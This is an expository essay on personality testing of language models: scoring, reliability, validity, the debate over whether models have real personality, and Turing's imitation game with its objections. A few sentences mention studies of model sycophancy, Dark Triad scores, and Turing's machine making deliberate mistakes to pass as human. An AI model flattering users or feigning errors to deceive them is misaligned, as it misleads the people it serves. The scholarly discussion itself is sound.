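# The objection that language models have no real personality: personality tests, the Turing test and the metaphysics of machine minds

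## What a personality test measures, and what "personality" can mean for a language model

Since 2022, researchers have given large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. They have reported that various models are agreeable, extraverted or low in neuroticism, often giving the human average for comparison. Some critics object that a language model has no real personality, which would leave the questionnaires with nothing to measure. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reply that such debates undermine the premise of the Turing test (a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person), abandon empirical method and risk sliding into metaphysics. The strength of either position depends on what a personality test measures in people and what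 "personality" means when a computer program answers the questions.

### Traits and the Big Five

A personality trait, as psychologists use the term, is a fairly lasting pattern in the way someone thinks, feels and behaves. *An English list of trait words* quotes a definition by Roberts and colleagues, in which such patterns reflect "the tendency to respond in certain ways under certain circumstances". A trait is therefore a disposition, and a talkative person still has it when sitting silently alone in a library. Noba's textbook module *Personality Traits* adds that traits imply stability, so someone who scores high on extraversion should be sociable in different situations and over time.

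That definition doesn't specify what produces the pattern. Gordon Allport's older definition does, describing personality as a "dynamic organization within the individual" of the systems that determine how a person adjusts to the world (quoted in *Personality Development during Teacher Preparation*). A machine could come much closer to meeting the first definition than the second, so some of the dispute about language models comes from a difference that already existed between textbook definitions of personality.

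The most widely used description of human personality is the Big Five. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists typical adjectives for each trait: curious and imaginative for openness, organized and reliable for conscientiousness, outgoing and talkative for extraversion, kind and forgiving for agreeableness, and anxious and tense for neuroticism. Psychologists found these five traits by asking people how well trait words from the dictionary described them, then looking for groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together. The method relies on the "lexical hypothesis", the idea that a language will have words for the differences between people that matter most. Language models learn from text in which people use these words about themselves and each other, so a model may well have learned which trait words go together before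 anyone gives it a test.

### From ratings to a score

Many of the questionnaires draw on the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 short statements, called items. The answers are self-reports, in which respondents rate how accurately each item describes them on a five-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate".

Two extraversion items will show the scoring. "Make friends easily" is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counts towards the trait. "Prefer to be alone" is reverse-keyed, so agreement counts against it. Under the IPIP rule, "very inaccurate" earns 1 point on a forward-keyed item and "very accurate" earns 5; on a reverse-keyed item the points run the other way. Suppose someone marks the first statement "moderately accurate" (4 points) and the second "very inaccurate" (5 points). The total is 9 and the mean 4.5. A real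 scale works in the same way with more items:

trait score = (sum of the item scores after reversal) ÷ (number of items)

Jiang and colleagues computed this mean for 619,150 people who took a 120-item questionnaire. The average was 3.41 for extraversion and 2.80 for neuroticism, so 4.5 would be a high score on either trait.

If another respondent marks both statements "very accurate", the points are 5 and 1, and the mean is 3, which looks fairly ordinary. The contradiction shows up in the standard deviation, which is 2, compared with 0.5 for the first respondent. When Jiang and colleagues tested BART, an early language model, its openness score was 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.00. Strongly agreeing with every item, an extreme case of what psychologists call response bias, would produce the same figures on a scale with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

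### When a score means something

Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores, across its items or across repetitions. If someone scores 4.5 on Monday and 2 on Thursday, and little has happened in between, the test is unreliable. Cronbach's alpha measures consistency across items, and it approaches 1 when respondents who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. IPIP reports an alpha of .82 for one ten-item extraversion scale.

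Alpha requires many respondents, and a single model is in a sense only one. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how much a model's answers varied across the items for a single trait. They concluded that two models, Alpaca and GPT-3.5, matched human consistency. Their figures support this for Alpaca, whose standard deviations ranged from 0.87 to 1.08, compared with an average of about 1 for people. The conclusion is harder to support for GPT-3.5, whose standard deviations ranged from 1.22 to 1.76.

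Validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. If a model rated itself as kind every time but insulted its users, its agreeableness score would be reliable but a poor measure of its agreeableness. Psychologists disagree about what validity requires, but they have standard checks for it. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave models a 300-item and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Extraversion scores on the long questionnaire should correlate with extraversion scores on the short one (convergent validity), and clearly less with agreeableness scores (discriminant validity). They looked for an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation. They also checked whether the models' scores correlated with scores on 11 related tests at least as strongly as human scores do.

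Factor structure is the pattern in which answers to different items rise and fall together across respondents. For example, people who talk to many strangers at parties also tend to make friends easily, but these habits reveal little about whether they worry at night. According to an eCampusOntario textbook, scores on the five traits are mostly independent, so describing a person takes five numbers rather than one. Confirmatory factor analysis checks whether a new group's answers fit the expected pattern.

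The last condition, measurement invariance, is that a test works the same way in the groups being compared, so that people with the same level of a trait get the same score whichever group they belong to. *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire* sets out the usual steps for checking this: first the items must group together in the same way in both populations, then each item must be linked to the trait equally strongly in both, and finally equal levels of the trait must produce equal scores. Take the item "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". Someone from a town without parties will score low on it however sociable they are, so comparing that town's average with a city's would be unfair. A language model doesn't go to parties either, so a model and a person who both score 4 on extraversion are not necessarily equally extraverted.

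This standard is hard to meet even among humans. Bai and colleagues cite a study of 12 East Asian and Northern European countries in which full invariance was difficult to achieve, though partial adjustments still allowed useful comparisons.

### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each word that might come next, and training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit a very large body of human writing. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) explain in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* that the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. At this stage, the model continues whatever text it receives and can do so in the style of almost any author.

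Developers then usually train the model further to be an assistant. They fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good replies, and often use human ratings of its answers to make the kind people prefer more likely. After this training, the model has a recognizable default manner, typically helpful and polite.

Researchers give a language model a questionnaire by writing a prompt, the text to which the model responds. In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) used a prompt containing the general instructions, the rating scale, a single item and the cue "Response:", after which GPT-3 supplied a number. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer. It might give "4" a probability of 0.6, "5" a probability of 0.3 and the remaining options the rest. A program usually picks one answer at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls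 how likely it is to pick the less probable answers, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one.

Miotto and colleagues drew 100 answers per question at each temperature setting above 0. At temperature 0, GPT-3 gave its age as 33 and its gender as female. At temperature 1, the ages ranged from 13 to 75, and 60 per cent of the answers were female. Average personality scores were much steadier, with extraversion going from 3.50 to 3.58, but individual answers can vary a good deal even when the average is stable.

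Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the probabilities of the answer options instead of sampling an answer. They presented each item separately, so that no answer could influence another. A model tested this way can't remember its earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them, as a person filling in a form might, so any consistency must come from something else.

The instructions written for human respondents are also hard to apply to a language model. Under the IPIP instructions, respondents describe themselves in relation to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, and it is unclear who those people would be for a model.

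### Three things the word can name

Some researchers use the word "personality" narrowly. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, a 2026 study, uses it only for patterns of questionnaire responses and disclaims any further meaning. Most of the literature uses the word for something more, in at least three different senses.

One meaning is intrinsic personality, the stable tendencies that belong to the model itself in its default state, whatever character a prompt assigns it. *PTCBENCH* (2026) calls this "native" personality and measures it by testing models under neutral conditions and averaging five trials. It is not obvious what counts as the default. Karra and colleagues left assistants out of their study, partly because developers can train such a model to display any personality they like. One could reply that the trained personality is now the model's own, much as an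 upbringing becomes part of a person.

Simulated personality is the set of traits a model displays while playing a character. A persona prompt describes the character, such as a retired nurse from Ohio who distrusts banks. In their review of the field, *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024) treat measuring a model's intrinsic traits and getting it to exhibit specified traits as separate research problems.

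Personality can also mean the impression a user forms of a model. People quickly assign traits to others from how they speak and act, and they do the same with chatbots. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) defines a model's "personality" as the differences between models that users perceive. Psychology has a counterpart in informant ratings, where a friend, spouse or boss fills in the questionnaire about someone else.

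Suppose an assistant with no assigned character responds to a real test item, "I see myself as someone who is talkative", with "agree", which scores 4 points. A prompt then gives it the persona of a lighthouse keeper who has lived alone for thirty years and dislikes conversation, and it answers "strongly disagree", which scores 1. A user asks the keeper when the ferry leaves, gets four paragraphs on tides and weather, and rates it 5 for talkativeness. These scores don't contradict one another, because they describe different things. The 4 is the default assistant's report about itself, the 1 describes the keeper as a character, and the 5 describes the behavior the user saw. We could check the 4 against long transcripts without a persona, the 1 against the description of the keeper, and the 5 against other users' ratings.

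Actual studies can be hard to classify. Serapio-García and colleagues needed variation between respondents for their statistics, so they told each model to answer in keeping with one of 50 short biographies. One mentions a love of mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter. These details indicate little about personality, but the instruction is still a persona prompt. The study therefore measured each model playing many thinly sketched characters, which is not quite the same as measuring it without a persona.

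### From the first studies to present uses

Researchers have only recently begun giving personality tests to language models. In April 2022 Karra and colleagues put a fifty-item Big Five questionnaire to models including GPT-2 and used a second program to classify the written replies. Jiang and colleagues followed in June with a multiple-choice version, and Miotto and colleagues tested GPT-3 in September. That December *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) reported that the surrounding text could shift a model's traits in highly predictable ways. In 2023 Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models and found stronger evidence of reliability and validity for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. But also in 2023, Song, Gupta and colleagues answered the question *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* with "We Don't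 Know!" and attributed their uncertainty to the tests.

Researchers now use the scores to compare models and to study their safety. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, finds that early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, whereas later ones score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) proposes using personality tests to catch toxic behaviour before a model goes into use, and *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) examines how much a personality prompt changes a model's performance from its baseline. Both uses need the scores to predict what a model will do outside the questionnaire.

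A third use is to have models stand in for human participants. Researchers write persona prompts from demographic data and survey the resulting "silicon samples". In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend this practice for generating hypotheses, but not as a replacement for studies of real people. They also say that simulating human psychology and assessing a model's own psychology must be evaluated by different standards. Bai and colleagues work on simulation, and state at the outset that they are not studying the model's intrinsic personality. They generate characters from census statistics, give them Big Five questionnaires and check whether the traits change with age as they do in human surveys.

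## The objection and the reply to it

The objection that language models have no real personality can mean at least three things. The strongest version is that a model has no mind and therefore no personality. A more modest one is that a model, whether or not it has a mind, has no trait stable enough for a test score to reflect. The weakest is only that questionnaires written for people can't measure a model's lasting tendencies, if it has any. Each version needs different evidence, and someone can accept the weakest while rejecting the other two. Bai and colleagues answer all three together in a short passage, without naming any critic.

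### No mind, so no personality

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) comes closest to the strongest version of the objection. It treats a chatbot as a simulator that can play any number of characters. A character can appear to have beliefs and preferences if the model plays it convincingly, but the simulator has none of its own, "not even simulated versions". On this view, users who coax a chatbot into making threats haven't exposed its real nature, because "there is no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the underlying model.

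Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their view mainly with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and keeps to it, whereas a chatbot makes up each answer as it goes, consistently with the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character is like the object. The conversation narrows the range of possible characters, but the model never settles on one. A questionnaire score would then describe whatever character the model was playing when it answered.

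The paper doesn't discuss personality tests, though, and it concentrates on models before developers train them to be assistants. A commercial assistant may keep to its usual manner much more consistently. The argument also needs the premise that personality requires a mind. Allport's definition, which places personality in an organization within the individual, arguably supports that premise. A definition of traits as tendencies to respond in certain ways doesn't support it, since something could have such tendencies without thinking or feeling anything.

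The claim that there is no mind is in dispute. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) keeps the role-play account and denies that simple chatbots literally have desires, but allows that a longer lifetime and persistent memory might make talk of desires legitimate. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out a view on which the model is a simulator and not a mind, yet its personas are "stable, reidentifiable dispositional profiles" with broadly coherent values and traits. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further, arguing that a character's mind exists whenever its behaviour has patterns that let people predict and explain it in terms of beliefs and desires. If a persona can have stable traits while the model that produces it has no mind, the model's lack of a mind is only weak evidence that the persona has no personality.

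### No stable trait

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues argue against stable traits in language models. They gave open-source models a Big Five questionnaire and a test of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, with the questions in 250 orders. Even at temperature 0, answers to the same question shifted with the order. In models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the answers still stayed above 0.3 on a five-point scale. They conclude that current models "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency".

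That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The paper compares the models' average scores with human norms, but a spread of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's answers change when the questions are reordered. Larger models also answered more consistently, and since models in the same family differ mainly in size, the inconsistency doesn't look like a fixed limit of the architecture.

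Other researchers report more stability. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* finds "coherent and relatively stable" profiles, with personality traits steadier than symptoms of mental illness. It also warns that the profiles may reflect common patterns in language, so stable scores wouldn't be enough to show that a model has psychological traits. Instability would still be a serious problem for anyone using the scores, whatever they think about minds.

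### Tests made for a different population

Complaints that human tests don't fit machines are older than the dispute about personality. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) collected several from researchers worried mostly about exams and tests of reasoning. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind said that psychologists' tests rest on many assumptions that may not hold for a language model. One is that someone who does well on a test will do well on a similar one. Heaven writes that a small change to a test can turn a language model's A into an F.

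Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply the complaint to personality. They call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait, much as it would be a mistake to conclude that a robot arm had died because a heart rate monitor attached to it showed 0. Their explanation is more practical than the phrase, which suggests a claim about what exists. Psychologists choose and score test items by studying a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and language models don't belong to it. The Big Five also summarize differences among people with bodies and social lives, and the differences worth describing among models may not be the same.

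Their formal version treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer to item *i* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × (level of the trait) + noise

Here α*ᵢ* is a constant for the item, and λ*ᵢ*, the factor loading, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Measurement invariance, in its strong form, requires the constants and loadings to be the same for models as for people. Suppose a model chose the middle option for every item about parties, however outgoing it was in conversation. Its loadings on those items would be close to zero, and the items would only pull its extraversion score towards the middle. Researchers can estimate the loadings separately for people and for models and check whether they differ. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study with the same lead author, found that models' answers didn't show the patterns of variation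 found in people's.

Sühr and colleagues also complain that many studies of model personality could hardly have produced evidence against the claim that models have personalities. In one human sample, the average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that picks the same option for every item on a balanced scale scores 3, which looks human. If a model's score were far from the human average, researchers could call that a different personality.

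None of this commits them to the view that language models lack personality. They write, "We cannot prove that LLMs lack personality", and propose to investigate only whether the model of personality behind the test explains a language model's answers as well as it explains people's.

### Six criteria for a trait

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) present the most systematic form of the objection in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They take six defining features of a personality trait from psychology and compare them with the published Big Five research on language models. They conclude overall that "none are fully met", but some of their verdicts on individual criteria are much firmer than others.

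A trait is supposed to be internal, rooted in how someone thinks and feels. Some studies found that models answer consistently enough to suggest an internal pattern, and Zierahn and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues among the few who propose that models have latent knowledge of personality traits. Other studies found that the answers change with the test's format, or argued that they mainly reflect a probability distribution over words. Zierahn and colleagues reject internal factors, largely because many other researchers do. This is their weakest argument. Every answer from a language model reflects a probability distribution over words, and an internal trait could help shape that distribution.

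They call the evidence on stability over time "insufficient and inconclusive". Some researchers got similar scores when they repeated a test but didn't report the usual test–retest coefficients, and another study found limited stability. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether models meet this criterion. Stability over time is also an odd criterion for a model whose parameters stay fixed unless its developer updates it, so the more interesting question is what happens when the conversation changes.

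They find the clearest problem in consistency across situations. Scores change with the wording of the prompt, the character the model is playing and the person it is talking to. But their longest list of citations here, eighteen works, concerns models that adopt traits a prompt explicitly assigns, which is evidence about simulated personality. An actor who can play both a miser and a saint may still have a steady personality offstage. Studies of small changes in wording are better evidence against a stable intrinsic personality, because they don't tell the model to be someone else.

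Traits should also differ between individuals. Most studies found much the same profile in every model, with high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism, though results for extraversion were mixed. Zierahn and colleagues attribute the pattern to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, later tested 244 models and found that differences between the models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores.

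The shared profile is a good reason not to use the scores to tell models apart, but it gives little reason to think that models have no tendencies. If everyone were equally kind, psychologists would have no use for a kindness scale, but people would still be kind. The shared profile is also hard to reconcile with the verdict on consistency, because separate studies would be unlikely to keep finding much the same profile if scores depended mostly on the prompt.

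On the fifth criterion, relevance to behaviour, Zierahn and colleagues report "mixed evidence". Models with an assigned personality wrote different essays and social media posts and took different risks. Yet models' self-reported traits didn't consistently predict their honesty, their social bias or their sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These results don't really conflict, because a prompt can change how a model behaves even if its self-ratings don't reliably predict its behaviour.

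Finally, a trait should aptly describe whoever has it. Zierahn and colleagues think it "highly implausible" that traits from a human vocabulary describe language models as well as they describe people, and point to items such as "I leave my belongings around". Models often refuse to answer such questions. Better wording helps with part of this problem. In *Personality Without Persons?*, items adapted for language models could adequately cover what they were supposed to measure, while the original items didn't. But when Tosato and colleagues rewrote items, turning "Is depressed, blue" into "Focuses on negative aspects", the answers were about as unstable as before.

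The review finds strong evidence against human traits on some criteria and unsettled evidence on others. But Zierahn and colleagues think that models may have "stable intrinsic characteristics" that differ from human personality and meet all six criteria. Their candidates include how strictly a model follows instructions, its style and its ability to adapt, and they want researchers to check any test of these for reliability and invariance in the same way. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly derives traits from what models do, such as whether a model states a plan at each step. Zierahn and colleagues would still keep the human questionnaires as a possible vocabulary for describing how a model comes across to the people working with it.

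### The reply in four steps

Bai and colleagues published their reply in October 2025, five months before *LLMs Aren’t Human*. They have in mind researchers who start from the idea that models lack "real personality" and then either reject personality scales altogether or try to devise non-human ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. Debates about whether models have real personality undermine the foundational premise of the Turing test.
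2. These debates depart from the methods of empirical science.
3. They risk turning into metaphysical speculation.
4. Even if models have no intrinsic mind, their purpose here is to simulate human personality, so researchers should test them exactly as they test people.

From this Bai and colleagues conclude that human personality scales are "both correct and essential".

The complaints about Turing, empirical method and metaphysics are all criticisms of the debate. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation, and someone might treat "real personality" the same way. If these complaints succeeded, they would give researchers a reason to stop asking whether models have real personality, but they wouldn't show that models have one or that a questionnaire measures it. The positive case for the scales has to come from the fourth premise.

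### Where the reply falls short

The fourth premise covers only simulated personality, so it doesn't answer the objection to scores for intrinsic personality. A human extraversion scale is a sensible way to check whether a model playing the lighthouse keeper who dislikes conversation comes across as introverted. But a hospital might instead want to know whether an assistant with no assigned character will be patient with frightened people. That assistant isn't simulating anyone, so the reason for testing it like a person no longer applies. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, which discusses the Myers–Briggs test, likewise distinguishes whether a model can consistently simulate a persona from whether it has stable response patterns when tested directly.

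Bai and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that they aren't studying intrinsic personality, but they don't keep to that limit. In their discussion, they dismiss the supposed need for specialized personality tests as "largely irrelevant", without restricting the remark to simulation. Yet in their review of earlier work, they recommend "novel testing approaches specifically tailored to LLMs". The two statements are compatible only if the first is about simulated characters and the second is about the models themselves, a distinction they don't make.

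Even for simulation, "exactly as people" is too strong a rule. It is natural to use the same test on a copy and its original, but the keeper could answer the questionnaire like an introvert and then write four paragraphs about the tides. Bai and colleagues don't follow that rule themselves. They split the 120 items into six groups because the model wouldn't answer them all at once, and they made it justify every choice. They also reject the standard checks of factor structure and construct validity because, in their view, those checks can't register gradual progress. These may be reasonable adjustments for an unusual respondent, but critics who want different tests for models are also asking for adjustments.

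Bai and colleagues also write that we "recognize" that models "possess no intrinsic mind". This wording treats the claim as established, although they introduce it with "even granting metaphysical perspectives", which could be read as a concession for the sake of argument. The claim is as metaphysical as its opposite, and *Where is the Mind?* and *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* show that philosophical work on the question continues. The reply doesn't need the claim, because a researcher who wants to simulate a population has the same reason to use human scales whether or not the model has a mind.

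Bai and colleagues also don't keep to their own distinction between empirical and metaphysical questions. They call it a metaphysical question whether models have human-like psychological structures, but then claim that such structures "manifest observationally" once a model simulates personalities well enough. In an appendix, they report giving the model the questionnaire 300 times with no persona and finding a "relatively stable and consistent pattern" on most traits, including a tendency towards low neuroticism. They call this pattern both a systematic bias and the model's "intrinsic tendencies". Other researchers who study intrinsic personality look for just such a stable pattern in a model's default answers, and Bai and colleagues found one by experiment.

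The charge of metaphysics has some force against the claim that a model can't have a personality because it has no mind, since no questionnaire result could count against that claim. It has very little force against Tosato and colleagues, whose case depends on how far scores move, or against Sühr and colleagues, who ask whether a statistical model fits, because their objections could be answered with better data. Bai and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere in their paper, where they call problems with the construct validity of personality tests for language models "empirical findings".

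### What the reply gets right

A researcher who wants to simulate people doesn't need the model to have a personality of its own. Readers can agree that Jane Austen's Emma is meddlesome, and could fill in a questionnaire on her behalf, without supposing that she exists. Rejecting a simulated character's scores because the model has no real personality confuses the model with the character it simulates. Bai and colleagues are right to resist that, and the general call to stop using human tests in the title of Sühr and colleagues' paper is too sweeping if it covers simulation as well.

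They are also right that a comparison with people needs a test that people have taken. Bai and colleagues want to know whether simulated 60-year-olds differ from simulated 20-year-olds in the way that real ones do. A scale for how strictly a model follows instructions would be useless for this, since there are no human scores to compare with. However, the human scale still has to be valid for the simulated characters.

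Simulation also avoids a problem that Sühr and colleagues leave open for their own proposal. Test makers need a population to calibrate a scale on, and nobody has settled what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many derived from a handful of pretrained ones, and researchers disagree about whether a single model should count as one respondent or as a whole population. For a simulated census sample, the reference population is the people it is supposed to resemble.

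## What Turing's argument assumes, and whether the objection undermines it

Bai and colleagues don't say what they think the Turing test's foundational premise is. Philosophers have disagreed about it since the 1950s, and some of the premises they have proposed leave much more room than others for doubt about whether a model has a personality.

### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions them by teleprinter and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. On the usual interpretation, the machine has to pass for a human being rather than a woman.

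Turing offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If the answer to the original question depended on the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", he wrote, one might have to settle it with an opinion poll, which he found absurd. By contrast, anyone can count how often interrogators guess wrong. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes, but he did not make this a rule for passing. He set no length for the game and no number of rounds, and scholars still disagree about what would count as a pass.

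The typed conversation hides appearance and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant to thinking, but it lets the interrogator bring up almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet ("I never could write poetry"), solves a chess problem and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764. The answer given is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the slip there, but he writes later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

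In the imitation game, the players' statements about themselves prove very little. The woman can type "I am the woman, don't listen to him!", but Turing points out that this won't help her, since the man can type the same thing. Players can also boast of their strength or heroism without having to demonstrate either. The game is therefore an odd precedent for a questionnaire made up entirely of respondents' statements about themselves.

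### Jefferson and the polite convention

Turing's paper comes closest to the dispute about personality in its answer to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He thought a machine could at most "artificially signal" pleasure or grief. A critic who grants that a chatbot sounds warm but denies that it is really warm makes much the same complaint.

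Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view makes it impossible to know that a machine thinks without being the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could know that another person thinks. He allowed that this position, solipsism, might be the most logical one, but it would leave each person believing that only they think. People avoid the argument by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

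Turing didn't propose extending this courtesy to every machine that produced a sonnet. He compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could sustain such answers "an easy contrivance". He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

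A defender of personality tests needs more than Turing's convention that everyone thinks, because we have no similar convention that everyone is kind or outgoing. We assume that a stranger on a train has a mind, but we learn whether he is patient by seeing what he does when the train is late. Giving a language model the same benefit of the doubt would credit it with thought but leave open whether it is agreeable.

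Turing briefly discussed kindness in his list of things people said machines could never do, which begins "be kind, resourceful, beautiful, friendly". He suspected that people were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for only one purpose. He also thought such claims were often the argument from consciousness in disguise, because people would dismiss any method a machine used to do these things as "rather base". That diagnosis fits a critic who rejects a model's apparent kindness merely because the model works by predicting words, but not one who has watched the model and found it kind only some of the time.

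### What passing would show

On the behaviourist reading, Turing defined thinking as a kind of behaviour. *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) traces this reading from Turing's Manchester colleague Wolfe Mays in 1952 to his biographer Andrew Hodges in 2014. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* develops it in detail in order to refute it. If intelligence simply meant passing the test, it would make no sense to ask whether an intelligent machine had failed for some extraneous reason, so Block replaces passing with a disposition to pass. He then replaces the disposition with a capacity, because an intelligent being could be paralysed or prefer to look stupid. The resulting definition of intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to whatever the other party types.

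Turing may not have held this view. In a 1952 broadcast, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes, he said "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". He also accepted that a thinking machine might play the game badly, so he can't have meant that thinking and passing the test are the same. Block writes in a later essay that Turing wanted to define intelligence, which goes beyond what Turing claimed. Still, when Turing calls the original question meaningless, he sounds as if he thought there was nothing further to find out.

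The philosopher James Moor defends an inductive reading, on which passing the test is good evidence of thinking but doesn't guarantee it. He argues that we explain other people's actions by supposing that certain processes go on inside them, and that we could learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. New evidence could overturn the conclusion that a machine thinks, for instance if a person turned out to have been operating it by remote control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that the evidence comes in degrees. One short game against a novice should raise our confidence a little, and many long games against skilled interrogators a great deal.

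Proudfoot rejects both readings and argues that Turing took intelligence to depend partly on how observers respond, as colour arguably does. On this view, an object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light, and a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator who can ask it anything. The main evidence is a 1948 paper in which Turing described an earlier version of the game. A weak chess player plays against either another weak player or someone working through a chess program on paper, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing discussed this game under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself.

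Proudfoot also points out that the game's result depends on the interrogator's verdict. A behaviourist could have just set the machine some problems, without deception or a human rival. That is a good argument against Mays and Hodges, but the case against Moor is weaker. It relies partly on Turing's agreement with the mathematician Max Newman that interrogators mustn't see the machine's method. Judges at a blind tasting can't see the label either, but the taste is still evidence of which wine they are drinking. The 1948 remark is also about what we *regard* as intelligent, so it may be only an observation about people's psychology.

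Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, combine Proudfoot's view with Moor's. Under stated conditions, they count a system as understanding language when an average observer's confidence that it does passes a threshold. They treat test results as evidence the observer can use. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent.

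### Objections to the test

Block argues against behaviourism with an imaginary machine. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large enough team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one party always responds sensibly. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It would respond sensibly for an hour whatever anyone typed, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

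Nobody could build such a machine. Block assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation uses 100 of them. The list would then contain

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition has to hold in every possible case, so even an impractical counterexample refutes it. This seems right, although someone could insist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that the machine does process information and so has some intelligence.

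The example is a much weaker objection to the other readings. A real machine that passes can't be using Block's method, which is why Proudfoot restricts her account to the actual world. But a real machine might still pass in some other unintelligent way.

Block's machine also bears on personality, because he expects that its programmers would have to simulate "some definite personality", and suggests his Aunt Bertha. The machine would then chat and fill in a questionnaire as Bertha would. If a trait is only a tendency to respond in certain ways, the machine is as sociable as Bertha, even though it has no mind. But if a trait has to be an organization within the individual, as Allport thought, only Bertha is sociable. So two people could agree about everything the machine would type and still disagree about whether it had a personality of its own.

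Another objection is that judges attribute minds to machines too easily. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might respond "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" According to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Block thinks it would be silly to make the nature of intelligence depend on how gullible people are.

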